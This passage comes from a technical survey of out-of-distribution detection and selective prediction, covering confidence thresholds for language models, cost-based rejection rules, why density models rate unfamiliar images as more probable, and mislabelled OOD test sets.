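*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem remains in current language models. It tested Phi-4-mini and two sizes of Qwen3 as decision models, which give a probability for each option on a fixed list. The ten shifted test sets included banking questions, reordered options and a mixed set of customer requests, half of which fitted none of the listed intents.

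Saeed and colleagues wanted at most 10% of accepted answers to be wrong. On labelled data from the familiar tasks and two other shifts, they tried thresholds from strict to permissive and kept the last one for which a statistical upper bound on the error rate stayed below 10%. When the confidence score was the top option's probability, the error rate among accepted answers still exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. With a learned score that also used the gap between the top two options and the probability of an answer in the wrong format, it exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 tests. The method's guarantee covers only inputs like the labelled ones, and Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

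An earlier version of their score included the distance between an input and the familiar data. They removed it because the score learned to treat answers to distant inputs as probably wrong. That was true for some shifts, but some distant inputs were easy, and the model gave confident wrong answers to some general-knowledge questions that looked familiar. The outlier detector of Kamath and colleagues failed because of the same weakness.

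*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) compared a single confidence threshold with separate thresholds set by question group and difficulty, using multiple-choice questions and the models Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. When the mix of question groups changed moderately, the single threshold let the error rate for some group exceed the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds, Qwen3 and Llama exceeded the limit in none of 500 trials on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, some models answered no questions at all.

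Salem and colleagues' method needs labelled examples from every group. If a group's threshold accepts n labelled answers and all are right, the 90% upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers is 1 − 0.1^(1/n), which first falls below 10% at n = 22. An engineer can collect 22 labelled answers for hard science questions, but not for a kind of input that nobody has anticipated. Saeed and colleagues tried to address this problem by assigning each input to the most similar known group and applying a strict threshold to inputs that resembled none, but the results changed little.

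Another approach trains the model to give an explicit "unfamiliar" answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trained Llama-2 7B to sort text into negative, positive and a third class for OOD inputs, using artificial examples for the third. On mixed test sets, this classifier had a lower error rate among accepted answers than methods using the highest probability or the energy score. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because the artificial examples gave it information about unfamiliar text that the other methods lacked.

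### Should a test score errors or outliers?

The outlier detector's failure supports Jaeger and colleagues' objection to scoring a detector by where an input came from instead of by the errors it catches. They add that work on OOD detection looks almost exclusively at new classes, and show how measuring error detection alone can mislead. ConfidNet, a method that trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, separated right from wrong answers on CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 88.9%, against 87.5% for the highest class probability averaged over dropout runs. But averaging over dropout runs also raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%. Because it made fewer errors, the dropout method had the better AURC, 0.067 against 0.073.

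Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six image datasets, including tissue samples from different hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras. The shifts are image corruptions, unseen varieties of known classes, new locations or hospitals, and entirely new classes. They compared 12 scores on convolutional networks and 9 on a Vision Transformer. No published method beat the plain softmax baselines across the whole range. Scores designed for OOD detection did best on new classes from very different datasets, but usually did worse than softmax on corrupted images and on unseen varieties of known classes.

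The results for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 show how much care the figures need. AURC is multiplied by 1,000 here, and lower is better:

| Test images | Right answers | Perfect ranking | Highest probability | Maximum logit | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 2 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | at least 41 | 93 | 94 | 89 | 98 |
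| With CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 184 | 226 | 221 | 224 | 226 |
| With TinyImageNet | 45.9% | 184 | 198 | 191 | 197 | 195 |
| With house numbers | 24.6% | 409 | 429 | 421 | 427 | 420 |

The last score comes from a network that DeVries and Taylor designed to output its own confidence. For the bottom three rows, Jaeger and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from new classes and removed the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier got wrong. Every remaining error is therefore a new-class image, and the share of right answers equals the share of familiar images, 1 − δ.

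House numbers seem to be the hardest case by far, but most of that figure comes from the mixture. There are 26,032 of them against 10,000 images in each of the other two sets. If a is the share of right answers, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of

1 − a + a·ln a,

because the system eventually has to accept the errors too. That gives 409 for the house numbers and 184 for the other two mixtures, so the highest probability is only 20 points from perfect on house numbers and 42 points from perfect on CIFAR-100. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share, confirms the order. For the maximum logit it is 92.9% on CIFAR-100, 97.6% on house numbers and 98.5% on TinyImageNet.

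The table also shows that the main finding is about performance across a range of datasets. ConfidNet was slightly better than the highest softmax probability in every CIFAR-10 row, but much worse on clean wildlife photographs, with an AURC of 143 against 62. The term "softmax baselines" also includes the version averaged over dropout runs, which scored 81 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and beat every method in the table on them.

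FD-Shifts doesn't test the failure that Kamath and colleagues found. It puts clean and corrupted images in separate test sets, does the same with known and unseen varieties, and leaves the classifier's mistakes on familiar images out of its new-class mixtures. Raw confidence also did well on unmixed questions in the text experiments. Its strong results in FD-Shifts are good evidence that it ranks errors well within one kind of input, but little evidence of how well it ranks them when clean and corrupted images arrive together.

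Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding errors can make softmax look worse than it is. When one logit is much larger than the others, the computer rounds the highest probability to exactly 1. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened to 82% of the Vision Transformer's outputs on CIFAR-10, so no threshold could separate them. The model's AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong answers was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers.

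### Separate costs for errors and unfamiliar inputs

Some users want to find new classes for their own sake. A biologist with wildlife cameras may care more about a species missing from the classifier's list than about a few mislabelled bears. A perfect error detector would flag the new species, since any label the classifier gives it is wrong, but it would also flag every mislabelled bear, and the biologist would have to sort through those too. Jaeger and colleagues accept that labels for outliers are appropriate in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier at all. They object to papers whose stated goal is to catch a classifier's errors but whose experiments test something else.

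Both goals fit into one formula if each kind of mistake has its own cost. Xia and Bouganis had named the combined task selective classification with OOD data, with one parameter for the relative cost of accepting OOD inputs. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule. Let c_in be the cost of rejecting an ID input, c_out the cost of accepting an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out the cost of accepting a wrong answer on an ID input. The system should reject x when

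(1 − c_in − c_out)·(1 − max p(y | x)) + c_out·g(x) > c_in.

Here max p(y | x) is the true probability of the most likely known class, and g(x) is the density of OOD inputs at x divided by the density of ID inputs. The first term measures uncertainty about the label, and the second measures uncertainty about whether the input is ID or OOD.

With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.3, the rule rejects an input with g = 0 if its confidence is below 0.83. If g is 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.93. Once g exceeds one third, the rule rejects the input at any confidence. The best rule therefore raises the confidence threshold as an input looks less familiar, much like the separate thresholds for encyclopedia and news questions.

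The two sides of the dispute correspond to two settings of c_in and c_out. If c_out is 0, the second term vanishes and the rule depends only on confidence. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the classifier's errors have zero weight and the rule becomes pure OOD detection.

Narasimhan and colleagues also proved that no fixed confidence threshold is always enough. Suppose the known classes are ape and bear, and meerkats are the only unfamiliar animals. One blurred picture has true probabilities of 0.45 for ape, 0.45 for bear and 0.10 for meerkat, and another has 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. A classifier trained only on apes and bears gives each of those classes 0.5 for both pictures, so any threshold accepts both or rejects both, although the second very probably shows a meerkat.

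Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, reached the same kind of rule and made the role of the shifted share explicit. With r(x) for the chance of a wrong label on an ID input, their score is

s(x) = r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃)·δ/(1 − δ)·g(x),

where ε₂ is the cost of accepting an OOD input and ε₃ the cost of correctly rejecting one. The system rejects x when s(x) exceeds the cost of rejecting an ID input. The factor δ/(1 − δ) is about 0.01 at a 1% share and 1 at a 50% share, so doubt about the source counts 99 times as much in the second case. This fits the change in ranking that Xia and Bouganis found as the OOD share grew.

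An engineer who can't quantify how bad each kind of mistake is can set limits instead, such as accepting at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs, and then minimise the error rate on the accepted ID inputs. Franc and colleagues proved that the best score is again a weighted sum of r and g. In their synthetic example with those limits, the error rate was 14.3% with the best single score and 13.3% with the combination. Another single score, with an AUROC of only 0.76, couldn't meet the limits, even though it had the highest OSCR of the single scores. OSCR is another common measure, which also takes the classifier's accuracy into account.

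These formulas penalise every accepted OOD input, even when the classifier got it right. For noisy images of apes or news questions, it is better to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong given everything known about the input, as Kamath and colleagues' calibrator does.

The harder problem is that g depends on OOD inputs that nobody has seen yet. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that without assumptions about the distributions, no method can reliably learn the best rule from ID data alone. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two methods. One substitutes an existing OOD score for g, though the score may be a poor estimate. The other learns g from unlabelled inputs that mix ID and OOD examples, as *SCOD* also does. A deployed system collects such a mixture every day, though it may contain few OOD examples.

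## Why do density models rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable?

The detectors in the last two sections mostly scored an input by a classifier's response to it. A likelihood score is instead the log-density, log p(x), that a generative model assigns to the input. The detector flags the input as out-of-distribution if the score falls below a threshold, usually set so that 95% of ID inputs score above it. On several standard pairs of datasets, the unfamiliar images get higher scores than the familiar ones.

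### From an image to a log-likelihood

The calculation is easiest to follow in a normalising flow, a network f that turns an image into a list z of equally many numbers and can be run in reverse. Training makes the lists resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the Gaussian's log-density at z. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Two other common designs are PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder (VAE). PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and adds up the log-probabilities. The VAE gives only an approximate likelihood.

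Papers usually convert the likelihood p(x) to bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. This is roughly how many bits an ideal compression program based on the model would need to store each pixel value, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on one dataset at a time and tested it on others, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

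| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of one constant colour | 0.589 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| SVHN | SVHN test images | 2.057 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value amounts to about 3,300 bits per image, or 2,290 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. PixelCNN and a VAE also gave SVHN the higher likelihood, and averaging five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than SVHN images.

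### Fewer alarms as the data get stranger

Suppose the threshold flags 5% of ID inputs and no OOD inputs. In a mixed test set of 10,000 inputs, the detector then does this:

| Shifted share | False alarms | OOD inputs caught | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | 5% |
| 10% | 450 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 250 | 0 | 2.5% |

Every alarm is false, and the alarm rate falls as the share of shifted data grows. The rate is lowest when half the inputs are unfamiliar, so an engineer who takes a low rate as a good sign would be most reassured at that point.

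The assumption that no OOD input raises an alarm is nearly true of one recent model. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.105 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using likelihoods from a flow trained by flow matching, a current method. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the threshold that flags 5% of CIFAR-10 images would flag about 3 in 10,000 of SVHN's house-number images.

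The falling alarm rate could serve as a crude batch detector if someone watches for too few alarms as well as too many. The engineer expects 50 alarms, give or take about 7, among 1,000 clean inputs. If 50% of the inputs were shifted, the count would fall to 25, which is easy to notice. If only 10% were shifted, it would fall to 45, which is well within ordinary variation.

Reversing the threshold, so that the detector flags inputs with high likelihood, would raise the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.895. But the detector would then accept the inputs it now correctly flags for their low likelihood, such as noisy images.

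### Simpler images score higher

The constant images in the first table suggest one explanation, that likelihood rewards simplicity. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a version of it for flows whose volume term is the same for every image. If two datasets have the same mean, a second-order approximation gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(H(Σ_q − Σ_p)),

where p on the left-hand side's log is the model's density, H is that log-density's matrix of second derivatives, and Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariances of the unfamiliar and the familiar data. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so data that vary less score higher. In a simple case, the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the OOD inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation. They score 0.375 nats higher per dimension, or 1,152 nats in total.

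SVHN and CIFAR-10 fit this description because their means are similar and SVHN has a smaller variance in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, but when they tested it by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, the likelihood of both datasets rose.

Corrupted images provide a wider test of this explanation. Bomatter and colleagues measured how well a low likelihood separates clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones. The AUROC was 1.00 for Gaussian noise, which adds fine detail, but 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for reduced contrast, which remove detail or variation. It was 0.33 for fog. Pixelation is a partial exception at 0.61, perhaps because it creates hard edges between blocks. Most of the results therefore fit the explanation. Under covariate shift, a dirty lens that blurs the picture would make this detector flag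 fewer images, while a faulty sensor that adds noise would make it flag more.

The shape of the latent density also matters. The analysis by Nalisnick and colleagues covers any log-concave latent density, which includes the usual single-peaked choices. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) replaced the single peak with a mixture of several, which is generally not log-concave. This lowered the likelihood of MNIST images under models trained on Fashion-MNIST, and of SVHN images under models trained on CIFAR-10.

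### Local detail outweighs content

A second explanation is that most of the likelihood comes from details such as edges and smooth patches, which look much the same in all photographs. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested this by building a model limited to such details. An ordinary PixelCNN predicts each pixel from all the pixels above it and to its left, while their local model uses only those within three pixels. Its samples are locally smooth but show no recognisable objects.

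After training on CIFAR-10, the two models scored as follows in bits per dimension:

| Test images | Full model | Local model | Saved by seeing the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |

The local model does exactly as well as the full model on SVHN's house numbers. On CIFAR-10, the full model gains 0.13 bits from what it has learned about the larger structure of the images. That gain favors CIFAR-10, but local detail alone favors SVHN by 1.12 bits, so the gain is far too small to stop the full model from rating SVHN as more probable.

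This result strongly supports the claim that local detail dominates. It is compatible with the first explanation, since smooth patches are easy to predict from their neighbours. It also shows that unfamiliar images do not always score higher, because both models assigned lower probability to the faces than to the CIFAR-10 images.

### Density is not probability mass

A third explanation also applies to data other than images. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log-density at distance r from the centre is r²/2 nats below its peak. Samples lie about √3,072, or 55.4, from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The log-density is therefore about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than where the samples lie, yet almost no samples fall near the centre.

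Samples rarely fall near the centre, where density is highest, because that region has so little volume. The volume available at distance r from the centre grows as r³⁰⁷¹. At half the usual distance, the log-density is 1,152 nats higher, but the available volume is smaller by a factor of 2³⁰⁷¹, or 2,129 nats, so the probability of a sample landing there is negligible. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell called the typical set. A detector that flags only low density will flag points slightly outside this shell but accept every point it encloses, including the centre.

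In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that images of house numbers resemble the points inside the shell. In support, they noted that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, even though it assigns high density to such images.

Earlier experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues only partly support this geometric explanation. In the ordinary Glow, house numbers had a slightly lower density under the Gaussian than CIFAR-10 images did, so they were not near its centre, and the volume term raised their total. House numbers still scored higher in a Glow trained with a constant volume term, where the Gaussian term must be responsible. The geometric explanation therefore fits the constant-volume Glow literally, but it fits the ordinary Glow only in the general sense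 that high density need not mean many samples.

A rival explanation is that the models are inaccurate. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, attribute this explanation to Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. If no house number could ever occur among CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. Real models don't, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), however, found that a generalised typical-set test worked well on the same kinds of comparison, and concluded that the failures of raw likelihood do not by themselves prove a model inaccurate.

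### The typicality test

If familiar inputs have a characteristic likelihood, a detector should be suspicious of scores that are too high as well as too low. The typicality test applies this idea to a batch of M images. Its statistic is

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images, an estimate of the model's entropy. To set the threshold, the tester draws many batches of M validation images at random, computes ε̂ for each and takes the value that 99% of them stay below. About 1% of unshifted batches should then raise an alarm.

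The share of batches that raised one was:

| Model and training data | Batch drawn from | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (no shift) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
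| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ten house-number images are enough to detect a shift that no threshold on low likelihood would catch. A plain t-test on the likelihoods did almost as well as the bootstrap test (0.44 with two images), so most of the gain seems to come from checking for unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones.

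Detection was worse in the last three rows. PixelCNN missed letters at every batch size, though the VAE detected them in batches of two, because PixelCNN's likelihoods for letters and clothing overlapped almost completely. Even with 150 images per batch, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 detected only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100. Glow trained on faces could not reliably detect CIFAR images, because their average likelihood was closer to the training average than the average for new faces was.

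### A mixed batch that cancels

In these experiments, every image in a shifted batch was OOD. Mixing in familiar images weakens this test, as it does other batch tests, and also creates a problem specific to ε̂. Because ε̂ depends only on the mean, OOD inputs with unusually high likelihoods can offset those with unusually low ones.

Take a batch of 100 images and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Suppose 80 are ordinary CIFAR-10 images averaging 3.464 bits per dimension, and 10 are house numbers averaging 2.389. The other 10 are photographs with just enough added noise to average 4.539. The overall mean is

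(80 × 3.464 + 10 × 2.389 + 10 × 4.539) / 100 = 3.464,

the same as for a clean batch, although a fifth of the images have shifted. A batch of 50 house numbers and 50 noisy photographs would have that mean too, so the test could pass a batch without a single familiar image in it.

A KS test on the same likelihoods compares whole distributions, so it could detect the surplus at both ends. But for the batch with 20% shifted images, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions would be about 0.1, even if the three groups' scores did not overlap. It would be 0.2 if all the shifted images scored on the same side of the familiar ones.

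Cancellation is impossible if the test scores one image at a time (M = 1), but the natural spread of likelihoods among familiar images can still cause errors. In the experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, single-image typicality raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790, but lowered it for CIFAR-10 against faces from 0.496 to 0.421. The images it rated least typical in the SVHN comparison were CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10 contained both the most and the least probable images in that test, so many familiar images were further from the average likelihood than the SVHN house numbers were.

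### Dividing by a second model

Another remedy is to ask whether an image is more probable under the familiar data than under images in general. The score is a likelihood ratio,

log p(x) − log r(x),

where r is a reference density, and a low value is suspicious. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe several choices of r. Ren and colleagues trained it on randomly perturbed copies of the training images. Schirrmeister and colleagues used millions of unrelated pictures. Serrà and colleagues needed no second network, because they measured how small a file an ordinary compression program such as PNG could make of the image.

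The complexity correction subtracts an image's PNG size from its negative log-likelihood under the model, both in bits per dimension, and treats higher scores as more suspicious. Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 5.5 as a PNG, while a house number takes 2.4 and 4.0. Likelihood alone would rate the house number as more familiar, because it takes fewer bits under the model. The corrected scores are −2.0 for the photograph and −1.6 for the house number, so the correction rightly rates the house number as more suspicious.

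The full PixelCNN model's likelihood can also be divided by the local model's. The last column of the table gives the average of this ratio, which is 0.13 for CIFAR-10, 0.00 for SVHN and 0.02 for faces, so the familiar CIFAR-10 images score highest once local detail is divided out.

These corrections depend on the reference suiting the data. Bomatter and colleagues tried PNG complexity on six pairs:

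| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood alone | With complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The correction improved detection on both pairs that used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and worsened it on the other four. An engineer who validated it on CIFAR-10 and then deployed it on faces would have had a detector much worse than guessing.

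### Would a perfect density model help?

A better model would remove errors of fit, but two arguments suggest that it need not remove the problem. The first concerns entropy. For unfamiliar data from a distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model P splits into

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits Q, and H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how varied its members are. A detector needs only the divergence, but the average negative log-likelihood is the sum of both terms. If Q is much less varied than the familiar data, the model can therefore give it a higher average log-likelihood than the familiar data despite fitting it poorly.

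A density model can rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable even when it matches the familiar data exactly. Let each familiar input be a sequence of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A typical sequence has 90 heads and a log-probability of −32.5. An unfamiliar coin that always lands heads produces 100 heads, which has a log-probability of −10.5 under the same model. The model rates this sequence as far more probable than a typical familiar one, although the familiar coin would produce it only about once in 38,000 attempts.

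The figures for Glow allow a rough estimate of the two terms. A Glow trained on house numbers encodes them in 2.057 bits per dimension, so their entropy can't be much higher than that. The CIFAR-10 model needs 2.389 bits per dimension for the same images, so at least about 0.33 must be misfit, or roughly 1,000 bits per image. It fits house numbers badly but still rates them as more probable than its own training images, because those images are more varied. The entropy of Q appears in both parts of a likelihood ratio and cancels on average, which explains why a good reference model helps.

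The second argument is about units. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density changes when the same data are written down differently. For an invertible change of representation f,

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

Suppose a brightness value x between 0 and 1 has density 2x. Then 0.05 has a density of 0.1 and looks like an outlier beside 0.95, which has a density of 1.9. If the camera stores x² instead, no information is lost, but the stored values are spread evenly, so both now have a density of 1. Le Lan and Dinh show that a transformation of this kind exists for a wide class of distributions in any number of dimensions. After it is applied, neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish one input from another, and other transformations can reverse the ranking of inputs by density.

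They conclude that an anomaly detector needs explicit prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly. This concern applies even though nobody picks a representation to defeat a detector, because pixels were not picked to help one. A likelihood ratio avoids the problem because changing the representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the best possible detector if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. This seems to contradict the two arguments, but they help explain it, because likelihood is then a ratio with a constant denominator. Images of house numbers are far from uniformly distributed in pixel space, so the condition fails there, but it may come closer to holding in another representation.

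### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce much better images than the flows of 2018, but their likelihoods still don't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) observes that exact likelihoods from diffusion models have the same limitation as those from earlier models. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, two recent comparisons report AUROCs of 0.091 and 0.545 for a diffusion likelihood. The figure depends heavily on the set-up, but neither result is good enough to be useful.

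Many detectors use reconstruction error instead. They add noise to an image, let the model remove it and measure how far the result is from the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain why this can also run backwards. The average error on OOD inputs minus the average error on ID inputs equals

(noise-removal difficulty of OOD inputs − noise-removal difficulty of ID inputs) + mismatch.

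The mismatch term is never negative, but the bracket can be negative enough to outweigh it if OOD inputs are easy enough to denoise. For example, the familiar points might be at −1 and +1 and an unfamiliar point at 0. Heavy noise hides which familiar point a noisy input came from, so the model's best estimate is close to 0. That estimate is off by about 1 for every familiar point but almost exactly right for the unfamiliar one.

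In this example the model's uncertainty between −1 and +1 is still informative. DUO therefore adds a second score, which measures how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. The developers set the weights with ID images only, using rotated and flipped copies as substitutes for OOD data when choosing which layer to read. Their AUROCs include:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | Average of 12 pairs |
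|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.484 | 0.584 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.496 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.427 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.544 | 0.897 |

The average has improved a great deal, but CIFAR-100 against faces remains close to guessing for all four.

Bomatter and colleagues run a flow backwards, from image to noise, and check whether the 3,072 resulting numbers look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic tests the shape of their distribution and another looks for repeating patterns among them. The method judges each input separately, but it works like a batch test in which the numbers from a single image are the batch. It scored 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.671 against faces. Across 19 types of corruption it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood. It still wrongly flags some familiar pictures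 with large plain backgrounds, which the flow fails to turn into proper noise.

### Density in a better representation

Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that the choice of representation could matter more than the choice of detector. A comparison by Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, supports this. They took features from large pretrained networks, without changing the networks, and used them to compare a small diffusion model with a Mahalanobis distance that uses one overall mean and no class labels. Ranking inputs by that distance is equivalent to ranking them by likelihood under a Gaussian, because the Gaussian's log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance.

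With features from the largest DINOv3 vision model tested, this simple density separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.983 and CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with 0.970. The same comparison lists 0.548 for the typicality test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On a harder benchmark of ImageNet photographs, the average AUROC rose with network size, from 0.707 to 0.887 for the Mahalanobis distance and from 0.614 to 0.882 for the diffusion model. Results were similar on text, where the two methods scored 0.903 and 0.900 at recognising customer requests outside a known list, using features from the language model Qwen3-4B.

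Likelihood can therefore work well when the features separate familiar from unfamiliar content. Li and colleagues object to features trained only to tell known classes apart, but this objection applies less to DINOv3, which was trained without class labels. The earlier caution about pretraining still applies, since DINOv3's training data may include similar images.

### A molecular study in which likelihood tracked error

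Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, tested whether likelihood from one model can be used to predict another model's mistakes. They trained a diffusion model on three-dimensional structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them, and a separate network, GEMS, to predict how strongly the molecules bind. They kept seven protein families out of the training data and used them as test sets, along with a standard benchmark and an ordinary validation set, for a total of nine.

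Likelihood behaved as its users would hope on eight of the nine test sets. Sets that were less like the training data had lower median likelihoods, and GEMS made larger errors on them. The correlation between median log-likelihood and mean absolute error was −0.880, but with only eight points the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.46 to −0.98. A correlation across test sets also doesn't show that a likelihood threshold would catch individual errors, and the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar structures overlapped considerably.

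The model rated the ninth set, the carbonic anhydrases, as more familiar than its training data. The bound molecules in this set are unusually small and simple, so the model showed the same bias toward simple inputs seen with house numbers. Graber and colleagues left this set out when they calculated the correlation. In a mixed stream of structures, increasing the share of carbonic anhydrases would have lowered the alarm rate, as it does with house numbers.

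They then added 18 measurements of the path that a structure follows as the model turns it into noise, such as how far the path wanders and how abruptly it changes speed. The detector then recognised carbonic anhydrases with an AUROC of 0.951, but its AUROC for a family of transporter proteins was only 0.639. Unlike the likelihood score, this detector was fitted to examples of both ID and OOD structures, and an engineer may not have OOD examples to fit it to.

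## Can the test set itself create or hide a failure?

Scoring a per-input detector on a mixed test set requires a correct label, familiar or shifted, for every input. If some labels are wrong, correct decisions can be counted as errors. A test set can also make a detector look better than it is, for example if every shifted picture was taken with a different kind of camera from the familiar ones and the detector responds only to the camera.

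### Known objects among the "unfamiliar" images

Suppose a tester labels 200 images as OOD for the ape-and-bear classifier, but 100 of them have an ape or a bear somewhere in the picture. Detector A recognises most of these animals, while the weaker detector B often overlooks them:

| | Real OOD images accepted | Mislabelled ID images accepted | Measured FPR95 | Correct FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
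| Detector A | 20 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 57.5% | 20% |
| Detector B | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 45% | 40% |

Detector A lets through half as many real OOD images as B, but the test ranks it lower. If a fraction c of the OOD set is really ID, and the detector accepts a share a of those images, then

measured FPR95 = (1 − c)·FPR95 + c·a.

If half the images in the OOD test set were actually ID (c = 0.5), a detector that rejected every real OOD image and accepted 95% of ID images would still have a measured FPR95 of 47.5%. Its AUROC would be about 0.75, because half the comparisons would be between two ID images.

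Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein showed in *In or Out?* that real test sets can be this bad. They took the sets that researchers commonly use as OOD data for ImageNet, inspected 400 random images from each, and counted those that contained an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They left out unclear cases. Their results include:

| OOD set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
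| Species (wildlife) | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

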